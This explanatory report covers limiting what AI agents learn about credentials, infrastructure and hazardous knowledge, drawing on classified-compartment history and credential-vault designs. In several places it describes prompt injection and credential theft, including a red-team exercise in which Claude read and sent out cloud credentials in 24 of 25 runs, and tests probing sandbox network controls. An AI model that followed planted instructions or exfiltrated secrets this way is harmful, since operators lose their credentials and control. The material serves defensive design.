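# Limiting what AI agents learn about dangerous resources in their environment

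## What need-to-know means, and how an AI agent comes to know things

Need-to-know is a security rule under which a person or program receives only the information needed for the current task. Governments apply it to classified documents, and employers apply it to payroll records and passwords. AI agents now work inside many of these organisations, where they can come across passwords, maps of computer systems and technical knowledge that would help someone do serious damage. An operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent to work, may want to withhold some of this information. How much an operator can withhold depends on what an agent is and how information reaches it.

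### Agents, context and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program, such as a search engine, a file reader or a command line, that the model can invoke by writing a request in a fixed format. Software around the model runs the request and returns the tool output, which may be a file, a web page, a command's result or an error message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of what recent emails say about an event, saved to a text file. The request sets off an email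 search, several retrievals and a write to disk, none of which the user specified.

The context is all the text a model has before it when it produces its next output, up to a fixed maximum size: the operator's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools, earlier messages and every tool output so far. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying agents with a company's in-house knowledge, describes whatever lies outside the context as "for practical purposes, nonexistent to the agent". That is usually right for a company's server names and passwords, but wrong for chemistry or common programming errors, which the model holds in its weights, the numbers that training set before the agent read anything. Saying that an agent knows a fact therefore means that the fact is in its context or its weights and can shape what it does next.

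A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent's code runs with restricted access to files and networks. Designs vary considerably. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's chat service runs code on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for a single session. Its desktop product, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the user's machine. The virtual machine can access only two parts of the disk, the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder.

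### Two rules that people often treat as one

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, records the official American definition of *need-to-know* as a determination that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out an authorised government function. The decision depends on the particular information and job. General trustworthiness is not enough, and formal secrecy levels are a separate test.

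Least privilege is the rule that a person or program can do only what its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the best-known statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, revising a version published in 1974. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error, and gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Others equate the two. One definition in *Need To Know*, a collection of such definitions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says the terms "express the same idea", with need-to-know generally used for people and least privilege for processes.

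The difference matters for AI agents because an operator can take back a permission but not what the agent read while it had one. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a system that accounts for this when it lends an agent extra permissions for minutes at a time. The system records that a session has touched sensitive data and keeps the record until someone discards the agent's context, even if the permission expired long before. In their hypothetical example, an agent loses access to private code just after minute 110, but at minute 125 the system still refuses to let it publish anything to a public project. They call the record an approximation because it cannot track data that the agent has already passed to an unrelated party.

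Another difficulty is that an access check happens when the agent reads information, before anyone can see how the agent will use it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on what agents disclose when they call tools, gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. The agent may have been allowed to read the address in both cases.

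Default settings can easily satisfy one rule without the other. A 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes a sandbox whose commands can by default write to the current working directory and its subdirectories, but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. This limits what the agent can change fairly strictly, but what it can learn only very loosely. The agent is even less restricted without a sandbox or permission rules. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that it can then reach protected data and authentication keys on their machines once they approve a prompt or the agent runs a shell command.

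Both rules also need someone to say what the task requires, which is hard to do in advance for agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent gets its task from a sentence its user writes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent needs only to reach that page and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The operator could wipe the context and work out new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent had learned. Or the operator could extend the permissions while text from strangers is still in the context. Neither option is satisfactory, and the researchers leave the problem open.

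### How information reaches an agent

An AI agent first acquires knowledge in training. That knowledge is stored in the model's weights, so it is present in every session and for every user. The developer can try to limit it, for instance by filtering the training data, but an operator who rents the model cannot remove it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that agents with tools may still rely on internal knowledge, often without any clear sign of it in the output.

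Instructions are easier to control. The operator writes the standing instructions and can leave secrets out of them, but can't keep secrets out of what a user pastes into a request. Tool descriptions also count as instructions, and outside suppliers often write them. The agent loses all of this when the session's context is cleared, but it receives the standing instructions again at the start of the next session.

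Files and other tool outputs are probably the main way an agent learns an organisation's secrets, because it fetches them as it works. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, links and stored queries, and load the material behind them when they need it. An agent can also learn a good deal before it opens anything. A file called test_utils.py in a tests folder suggests a different purpose from a file of the same name in the core program code, and sizes and timestamps also give hints. An operator can block much of this information by keeping files out of the sandbox or filtering tool outputs before they reach the model, but an agent that cannot look around may not find what it legitimately needs.

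Tool outputs pile up during a long task, and developers have ways of clearing them. In compaction, the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary in a fresh context. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* describes the purpose as saving space and keeping the model's recall accurate. Compaction is not meant to hide information from the model, and a password that looks useful for the rest of the task could well survive into the summary.

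Stored memory is meant to outlast the session, so an agent can write notes to a file and read them days later. Anthropic lists product memory, project instruction files, shared workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents among the things that persist, and warns that malicious text in any of them reloads each time the agent starts. An operator can switch memory off or erase it, but the agent then has to learn the project again.

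Messages from other agents can either limit or increase an agent's exposure to sensitive information. A lead agent may send a sub-agent to read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and receive a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent doesn't learn the sensitive details if the summary omits them, but any that are included enter its context and remain there after the sub-agent's session ends. Operators can restrict which agents communicate and in what format, provided they know all the channels the agents share.

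Finally, an agent can infer a withheld fact from other facts that nobody withheld. The operator then has no single file or message to block and can only remove clues, which requires guessing beforehand which ones together reveal the fact. Deleting the agent's conclusion does not help much, since the agent can reach it again in a new session if it sees the same clues.

### Dangerous resources and the ways they do harm

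Credentials are the most familiar dangerous resources an agent may encounter. They are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that a request is authorised, and an owner can replace a stolen one. Infrastructure information describes how computer systems fit together, including server addresses, backup locations and connections between networks. These facts are harder to withhold because an agent often needs some of them to navigate those systems, and they are harder to change once they have leaked. Hazardous knowledge is technical understanding that could help someone cause grave harm, for example with a pathogen or a software attack. No owner can revoke this knowledge, and it may already be in the model's weights.

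Anthropic sorts the sources of harm by who or what starts it. A user may misuse the agent, through malice or carelessness. The model may misbehave by taking a harmful step that nobody asked for, perhaps because a restriction kept it from finishing its task. Or an outsider may attack the agent, typically through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, a line in an email might tell the agent to forward the user's files.

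Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize genuine instructions, and they mark which passages are data. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that these methods add a distinction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The Centre prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a trusted assistant that someone with less authority can persuade to use its powers on their behalf.

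An operator cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read, either. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Agents have poor information about where instructions come from.

The main argument for withholding is that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether through a user, an attacker or the model itself. Training a model to behave well makes a bad action less likely but does not rule it out. The argument is strongest for credentials and weaker for hazardous knowledge, which may already be in the model's weights.

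### A failing build

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a software build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. This build also runs tests, some of which store and fetch records in a database, and then publishes the program to the company's live servers. It is failing at the tests. The machine that runs the build holds a deployment token (the credential that authorises publishing), the address of the database, and a script that copies the database to storage every night.

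It helps to split the question of whether an agent needs access to one of these items into four: whether it needs to know that the item exists, to know where it is, to know what it contains, or only to be able to use it. UNC Charlotte's *Standard for Business Requirements for Access Control* (2015) makes a two-way split for the university's staff, applying need-to-know to information and need-to-use to equipment, applications, rooms and procedures.

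| Item | That it exists | Where it is | What it contains | Use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment token | Yes | No | No | No, if someone else publishes the repaired program |
| Database address | Yes, because the tests connect to a database | Only if the settings are at fault | Only if the address itself is wrong | Yes, through the test program |
| Backup script | No | No | No | No |

Without the token, the publishing step will fail. An agent that doesn't know the operator withheld the token on purpose may assume it is missing by mistake and start searching for another. A short notice that a token exists, and that publishing is not part of the job, removes that reason to search. But a hijacked agent would also learn from the notice that there is something worth finding, so the operator has to weigh that risk against the benefit.

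An agent can use the database address without reading it. The test program can look up the address and connect to the database while the agent sees only whether the tests passed. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protected object" for something similar. Other programs can know that the object exists, but they can reach its contents only through the program that manages it. Credential vaults apply the same idea to keys.

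The backup script gets four noes, which makes it the easy case in theory, but it is perhaps the hardest to handle in practice. Listing the folder reveals the script's name and location. Its text probably repeats the database address, so an operator who hides only the settings file leaves the address exposed. Even if both files are hidden, the error message from a failed connection may include the address. A sandbox that restricts writing but not reading would stop the agent from altering the script, but it wouldn't stop the agent from learning any of this information.

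The answers can also change partway through a task. If the tests fail because someone moved the database and the settings still give the old address, the agent does need to read the setting, and either the agent or a person has to enter the new address. In Parkinson and colleagues' own build-repair example, the agent first gets read access to diagnose the fault, asks for write access six minutes later, and gives up both once the fix is in. An operator could release information in stages too, starting with the error log and opening the settings only if the log points there. But the agent could not give up the address as it gives up a permission, so the operator would have to discard the context and check that the agent's notes did not contain the address.

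## Compartments in classified work: the human precedent

Governments have applied need-to-know to people for decades, and official inquiries have documented many of its failures. In the United States, a person may have to pass several tests to read a classified document. Clearance is the government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A compartment is a body of information open only to people an official has formally admitted. A Top Secret clearance does not admit anyone to a compartment, and someone inside a compartment still has to meet the need-to-know test for each document.

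### An access decision, step by step

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned these tests into mathematics that a computer could apply. In their model, a subject is a running program that acts for a user, and an object is a file or other piece of data. Every subject and object has a level and a set of need-to-know categories, which play the part of compartments. The levels form a single ladder, so any two of them can be compared. The categories have no order. One set outranks another only if it contains everything in it, and often neither set contains the other. A subject may read an object only if both of these conditions hold:

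level(subject) ≥ level(object)

categories(subject) ⊇ categories(object)

Suppose an engineer on a weapons project has a Secret clearance and belongs only to the Design category. The engineer's program tries to open a Secret report that compares a bomb design with the factories' delivery dates, and so is labeled both Design and Production. The request meets the first condition because the levels are equal, but it fails the second because the engineer lacks the Production category, so the computer denies access. Raising the engineer's clearance to Top Secret would not change the result. The request will succeed only after an official admits the engineer to Production.

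The level condition is usually called "no read up". Bell and LaPadula noticed that it leaves a gap. A program that may add text to a file can add something more secret than the file's label, and people with lower clearances can then read it. In later volumes of their work, they closed this gap with a second rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down". A program that is reading one object may write to another only if the second object's level is at least as high and its categories include all of the first's. With the report open, the engineer can add notes to a Secret file marked Design and Production, but not to a Secret file marked Design alone. Some recent designs for AI agents attach similar labels to data.

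Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts with no forbidden access, keeps its labels fixed and tests every new request. The proof also works if officials raise clearances, admit people to more categories or declassify files. They thought changes in the opposite direction, such as lowering a clearance during use, raised severe doubts about whether the system would be workable. Their model also lists only what each program can read now, not what it read earlier. Parkinson and colleagues try to fill that gap by recording what an agent's session has touched, as described in the previous section.

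Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that their theorem does not address whether a system is useful. A computer that refuses every request satisfies it. Evidence of how secrecy hinders work has to come from organisations that tried to work under it.

### What Groves kept apart

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known case. Its head, General Leslie Groves, divided the work among sites and controlled travel between them. Staff at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, while staff at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with others.

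Los Alamos was an exception to compartmentalization. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to talk freely inside the fence and accepted tight controls around it in return. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had set by June 1943. Anyone who could work more effectively with a written document could have it, group leaders could release particular facts, and nobody regulated conversation. Groves complained that the weekly colloquium ranged too widely over the project. Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

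The project tightly restricted information sharing between sites but only loosely restricted it within its most secret site. Each approach led to one serious failure.

### Fuchs had a need to know

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Hans Bethe, who ran the Theoretical Physics Division, told the FBI after Fuchs's arrest in 1950 that Fuchs had never tried to draw confidential information out of colleagues. Fuchs knew as much as anyone and did not need to ask many questions. Another physicist, Victor Weisskopf, thought Fuchs's own work had put him in a position to know everything at the laboratory. According to the National Park Service, Bethe had also called him "one of the most valuable men in my division". Even a stricter need-to-know rule would probably have let Fuchs see most of what he stole,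 because he was helping to create it.

Fuchs also carried knowledge across the compartment boundary between sites. Before he moved to Los Alamos in about August 1944, he worked in New York with the engineers who were planning a uranium-separation plant for Oak Ridge. One of them told the FBI of about eight meetings with him on the plant's process design. Each job gave him a legitimate reason to know its secrets, and he still knew those from the first when he started the second.

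Fuchs's behaviour gave little warning. The physicist Martin Deutsch recalled that almost every scientist at Los Alamos discussed whether to tell the Soviet Union about the work, and some favoured doing so even without Washington's approval. Fuchs was the only one Deutsch knew who stayed out of these discussions, so a security officer listening for suspicious talk would have suspected nearly everyone else first.

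Oscar Seborer, a second spy, was an Army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits and helped prepare for the first nuclear test. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, conclude from laboratory documents that he had only a limited view of the project. He probably knew a good deal about the circuits and perhaps the general idea of implosion, in which explosives compress the bomb's core. They judge that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful to the Soviet programme. This is some evidence that a narrow job limits what a spy can give away, but Fuchs was also a far more capable physicist, so access doesn't explain all of the difference.

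### Oak Ridge did not know what it was storing

The harm at Oak Ridge came from withholding too much information. Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled that the plant's senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, while the workers below them did not know what they were making. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the explosive uranium in its samples despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos. When the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting the plant, the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

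At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, a solution of uranium in water. They told him they would handle the purified material the same way. The Army had worked out how much purified uranium a bomb required and knew the plant would never hold that much at once, so it believed there was no danger. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium atoms. Feynman said a chain reaction in water takes less than a hundredth as much material. Such a reaction would have released enough radiation to kill the people nearby, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

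Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to deliver the results. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the wall, and neutrons pass through walls. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant unless they were fully informed. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. Staff then formed groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant.

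Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from many years earlier, and he may have embellished the dialogue. Other sources support the outline of his account. *Searching for a response* (2019), a scholarly paper on Feynman's wartime electronics, confirms that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor, to prevent disasters caused by inexpert technicians who handled enough uranium to start a chain reaction. The National Park Service's biography of Feynman also records that he briefly worked on nuclear safety there. Neither source confirms the colonel's five minutes or the boxes behind the wall.

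The staff at Oak Ridge did not know that water was a hazard, so they had no reason to ask about it. The physicists who understood the hazard could not see the plant. A need-to-know system that relies on people to request the information they lack will miss needs they don't know they have.

Secrecy also slowed ordinary work. Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and he got permission to tell them. The group had finished three problems in the previous nine months, and it finished nine in the next three. Feynman credits the explanation, but the group also had a new leader, replacing one who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and it began to run two or three problems at once. Some of these improvements came from the soldiers' own enthusiasm, so telling them helped, but it is hard to say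 how much. Telling them also carried a risk, because they came from the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, as did the spy Seborer.

Loyal people can undermine a compartment simply because it is inconvenient. After the war, Los Alamos kept its secret documents in a guarded vault. The official who decided which ones to declassify grew tired of walking to it and had the whole library copied into nine filing cabinets in his own offices. While waiting for him one Saturday, Feynman guessed that a physicist would choose the combination 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*, and it opened all nine cabinets.

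### From sharing more to leaking more

The 9/11 Commission found a modern version of the Oak Ridge problem. The CIA had learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not place them on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI began to look for them too late. The failure had several causes, including confusion about legal limits on sharing, but the Commission's 2004 report also criticised need-to-know directly. Need-to-know depends on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information, and the Commission thought that assumption no longer suited the threat. It wanted agencies to have incentives to share information.

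Agencies did share more, and the State Department made diplomatic cables available on a military network that carried information up to the Secret level. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied several hundred thousand documents from that network and gave them to WikiLeaks, including about 250,000 cables from embassies around the world. An analyst working on Iraq did not need most of those cables. After the leak, the State Department cut off the network's access to the cables, the Pentagon restricted removable storage, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes.

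Edward Snowden's disclosures came two years later. He was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) and had worked as a systems administrator, a job with broad access to machines whose contents the administrator has no reason to read. The NSA's director announced a rule that would require two people for certain administrative actions. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) called the release the largest and most damaging in the history of American intelligence. More than three years after the leak, the committee was still worried that the agency had not done enough to prevent another on the same scale.

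In another case, in 2022, Jack Teixeira posted classified material on the chat service Discord. He was a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, and he had read the material on the systems he maintained, which included a Top Secret network. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to fifteen years. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) gives an unusually full account of how the rule broke down. It states that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence stored on it. Many people in the unit believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find.

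Part of the trouble was that the official definition of need to know, from a 1995 executive order, leaves the decision to whoever holds the information. That works when one officer hands a folder to another, but nobody hands anything over on a searchable network, and the investigators judged the approach insufficient for digital material. The rules for compartmented intelligence now also oblige readers to acquire only what their jobs require, but this relies on their honesty, which was missing in this case.

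Colleagues caught Teixeira reading intelligence in the summer of 2022, long before his arrest, and again in September, when he was copying something onto a sticky note. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. His superiors twice ordered him to stop, but in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. Security officials received only a much-reduced account of these incidents, because some members of the unit feared the officials would overreact. On night shifts, when his crew's main duties were to watch the air conditioning and answer the telephones, nobody monitored what anyone printed.

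The unit had also invited its computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Feynman had reasoned the same way, but the Inspector General found the briefings improper. That finding is largely compatible with Feynman's example, because he got permission for one lecture about the purpose of a particular calculation. The unit's briefings contained more highly classified information than anyone needed to understand its mission, and they made it unclear who was entitled to ask for more.

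According to the Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*, the Air National Guard disciplined fifteen people and removed several commanders. The department promised better enforcement of need-to-know for electronic and paper documents, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour and better security training. It also restated that clearance and need-to-know are "two fundamentally distinct concepts", a distinction Bell and LaPadula had written into their equations fifty years earlier.

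### How good the evidence is

Nobody can count the leaks that compartments prevented. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) gives figures from the Manhattan Project's official history for the failures that investigators found: more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Southern clergymen who had mentioned the energy in uranium 235 in their sermons, and traced the references to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. The totals could mean that secrecy was failing or that investigators were thorough, and there was no similar project without compartments to compare them with.

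Even the list of known spies is incomplete. Historians publicly confirmed Seborer's espionage only in 2019, although the FBI had learned of it in 1955. The record of harm caused by withholding information is just as incomplete. The danger at Oak Ridge was discovered because one physicist insisted on a visit, and other mistakes may never have been traced to missing information.

There is reasonably good evidence that compartments limit how much one disloyal person can take, since each of these leakers took what their access allowed. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could reach far more than their jobs required, so their cases show weak enforcement more than a flaw in the rule itself. Fuchs is a harder case, because even perfect enforcement would have left him with the design of the bomb. Almost nothing is known about how often compartments stop people from leaking in the first place.

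### What the human system takes for granted

Compartments work alongside other features of human life that officials rarely have to mention. An operator needs to check whether each one also applies to an AI agent before using the same rule there.

A clearance belongs to one identifiable person, whose memories and character persist from day to day. An agent does not have this stable identity by default. One account name may cover many sessions, each with different information in its context, and the operator may replace the model behind it. To make up for this, the operator can give each session its own identity, record what it has read, and grant it a clearance that expires when the session ends.

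The comparison with human vetting holds in part. Background checks look for debts, loyalties and past conduct, and they missed Fuchs. Teixeira's check turned up some negative information, but he got his clearance and nobody told his unit. An agent has no private life to investigate, though a developer can test a model in thousands of trial situations, which no employer could do with a recruit. These tests show only how the model behaved under test conditions. A prompt injection can still redirect an agent in the middle of a task, and the closest human equivalent is sudden blackmail.

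Operators should not rely on fear of punishment to restrain an AI agent. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, but we have no good reason to assume that this prospect deters the model as prison deters a person. An agent that follows text planted by an attacker may not recognize that it is doing anything wrong. Punishment is also less central to the human system than it appears. *Secrecy*, an appendix to a 1997 American commission's report, describes violations as occurring "with relative impunity" because the legal basis for secrecy is so unclear. The Manhattan Project's history likewise attributes discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. The nearest counterpart to these motives in an agent is whatever disposition its training produced.

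Limits on human memory and speed gave security officers time. Weisskopf thought Fuchs would have had to write pages of notes to pass on the essentials, unless he was talking to a highly skilled scientist. Teixeira typed out passages for months before he began taking documents home. An agent can read a large folder in minutes and repeat a password exactly for as long as it stays in the context. However, an operator can make an agent forget by clearing the context and erasing any saved notes, which nobody could do to Fuchs when he left New York.

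Fuchs was also one person, who could attend only one meeting at a time, and the Soviet Union had to wait for him to travel to Santa Fe to meet his courier. AI agents don't have this limit, because an operator can run hundreds of copies of one model at once. An attacker's trick that works on one copy will probably work on many. Giving each copy a separate compartment helps only while the copies cannot exchange what they find. If they share a folder or a message channel, they can piece together information that no single copy was meant to have. Security officials call this the aggregation or "mosaic" problem.

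## Credential vaults: letting an agent use a key it cannot read

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The colleague pasted it. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of them. These runs all used one well-made prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

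Training against prompt injection often works, but it did not help in this exercise. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 tries. But this training mostly teaches a model to distrust instructions in web pages, files and other material that it reads for the user, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic's safeguards assess an action largely by what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

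Training a model to refuse every request to send credentials would also block legitimate requests, such as moving a key to a new server. Asking the user to approve each step probably would not have helped much, because the employee had already agreed to run the prompt and Claude Code's users approve about 93% of permission requests.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked. A network rule could have blocked the outgoing message, or a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach. But many jobs require a cloud account, which an agent cannot use without access to its credentials. Credential vaults are meant for these jobs. They let the agent know that a key exists and use it without learning what it contains.

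### One request, step by step

A credential vault is a service outside the agent's reach that stores credentials. It uses a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, to attach them to the agent's permitted requests. OpenAI documents a simple case in which one of its hosted agents requests a user's account details from GitHub, a code-hosting service.

1. Before the session, the operator stores a GitHub token in the vault under the name GITHUB_TOKEN and lists api.github.com as the only address that may receive it.
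2. When the session starts, the sandbox receives a variable called GITHUB_TOKEN. It contains a placeholder, a string that is useless anywhere else.
3. The agent writes a request to api.github.com and puts the variable where the token belongs, in the header (the part of a request that carries login details).
4. The request leaves the sandbox through the proxy. The proxy checks the destination, swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
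5. GitHub accepts the token and returns the account details, which reach the agent without the token.

If the agent prints the variable, it sees the placeholder. If planted text persuades the agent to send the variable to an attacker's server, the network rules may block the connection, and if they don't, the attacker receives only the placeholder. OpenAI keeps separate lists of the hosts that the sandbox can contact and the hosts that can receive each secret, so an operator can let an agent read a website without trusting that website with a key.

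The proxy also has to replace the placeholder in the right part of the request. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the documentation for a similar product, warns that agents often build the body of a request from material they are working on, so replacing placeholders only in the header exposes less. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to post its placeholder as a comment on a public GitHub page. GitHub is an approved destination, so a proxy that also replaces placeholders in the body would publish the real token. Anthropic's vault replaces them in both places unless the operator restricts it.

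Anthropic's proxy alters only outgoing requests, so an agent can still read any secrets that responses contain. For example, some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary token, which arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises operators to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

Several other companies use placeholders in the same way. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini agents, in which the sandbox holds a token whose value is "dummy". Docker's *Manage credentials* describes another, with an optional setting that sends the real token into the sandbox. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents a variant without placeholders. The platform runs each tool in its own container, an isolated package of software and files, and gives a secret only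 to the container whose tool needs it. The agent runs in a separate container that receives no secrets.

Many agents still have no such protection. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys, including credentials for GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Every program on the machine could read another agent's settings file, which held all of that agent's stored credentials. Maiti designed a credential proxy in response.

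### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents, a service released in April 2026, runs Claude on Anthropic's computers for other companies. In its original design, one container held the software that calls the model, the code that Claude writes and the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could therefore steal the credentials just by convincing Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

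Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but decided not to rely on that, because it would have meant assuming limits on what Claude could do with a restricted token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, it moved the controlling software out of the container and kept the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

Anthropic handles tokens for code repositories differently from tokens for other services. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the operator supplies a repository's token when creating the session. The service uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox and builds the token into the copy's link to the original. Claude can then download and upload changes with ordinary commands, without handling the token.

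For most other services, Claude uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The vault holds the tokens for these services. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives a separate token that identifies the session, finds the matching service token in the vault and makes the call. Even the software that runs Claude does not receive the service token.

The repository arrangement is harder to assess because the article doesn't explain how it keeps tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Git, the usual version-control program, stores a token built into such a link as plain text in the repository's settings, where any program in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic states that its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, so it presumably does something different.

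Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes an outside test of parts of the system in April 2026. The company ran commands inside a sandbox and tried to get around the network controls by removing the proxy settings, connecting directly to public addresses and contacting the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. All of these attempts failed. The company called the vault the platform's strongest security property, but it based that judgment mainly on Anthropic's account of the design. The tests it described covered the sandbox and network around the vault.

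Pluto Security also found that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and its standing instructions, so any key left in them was unprotected. Anthropic's vault now offers placeholders for environment variables, but these protect a key only if the operator uses them. One readable variable held the token that the sandbox presents to the proxy. The testers could not use the token from another container, but it listed all seven addresses the sandbox could contact, of which they had approved only one. Anthropic had added the other six for its own operations without showing them in the customer's settings.

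Some readable token is hard to avoid, because the sandbox has to identify itself to something. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* acknowledges that agent-written code can read one key in environments that customers connect to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits the harm by allowing that key to be used only for connecting an environment.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

Corvic, a company that sells software for running agents, tested a vault more directly in September 2026. Its researchers, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, ran checks from inside the sandbox of their own product. In this product, code written by the agent names a stored connection, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault supplies the login. They looked for four properties:

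- Code in the sandbox cannot read the credential in its environment variables, in the requests it prepares or in the usual places on disk.
- The vault attaches the credential to requests for the connection's own address and to no others.
- The sandbox has no cloud account of its own that could serve as a substitute for the vault.
- Operators manage every connection centrally, and the sandbox sees descriptions of the connections but not their secrets.

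The team ran two experiments, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Each was supposed to include a positive control, a login that should succeed. For negative controls, the team sent requests to unrelated services such as OpenAI's and to echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive. None of these should have received the credential. Both kinds of control are necessary, since a sandbox with no network connection would pass the negative controls because it could not send the key anywhere.

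All 16 security probes gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the user although the code supplied no credential. The team found no secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, and none of the 12 credential files it looked for existed. The echo services returned no token, and OpenAI's service replied that the login was missing. Requests to two cloud providers' credential services timed out.

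The FRED connection failed because the vault was set to put the key in the request's header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a message that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, and they describe this case as a functional failure with a secure outcome. But the failure weakens part of the security result, because the team searched the disk only during the FRED experiment. No login succeeded in that experiment, so the search lacks a working positive control.

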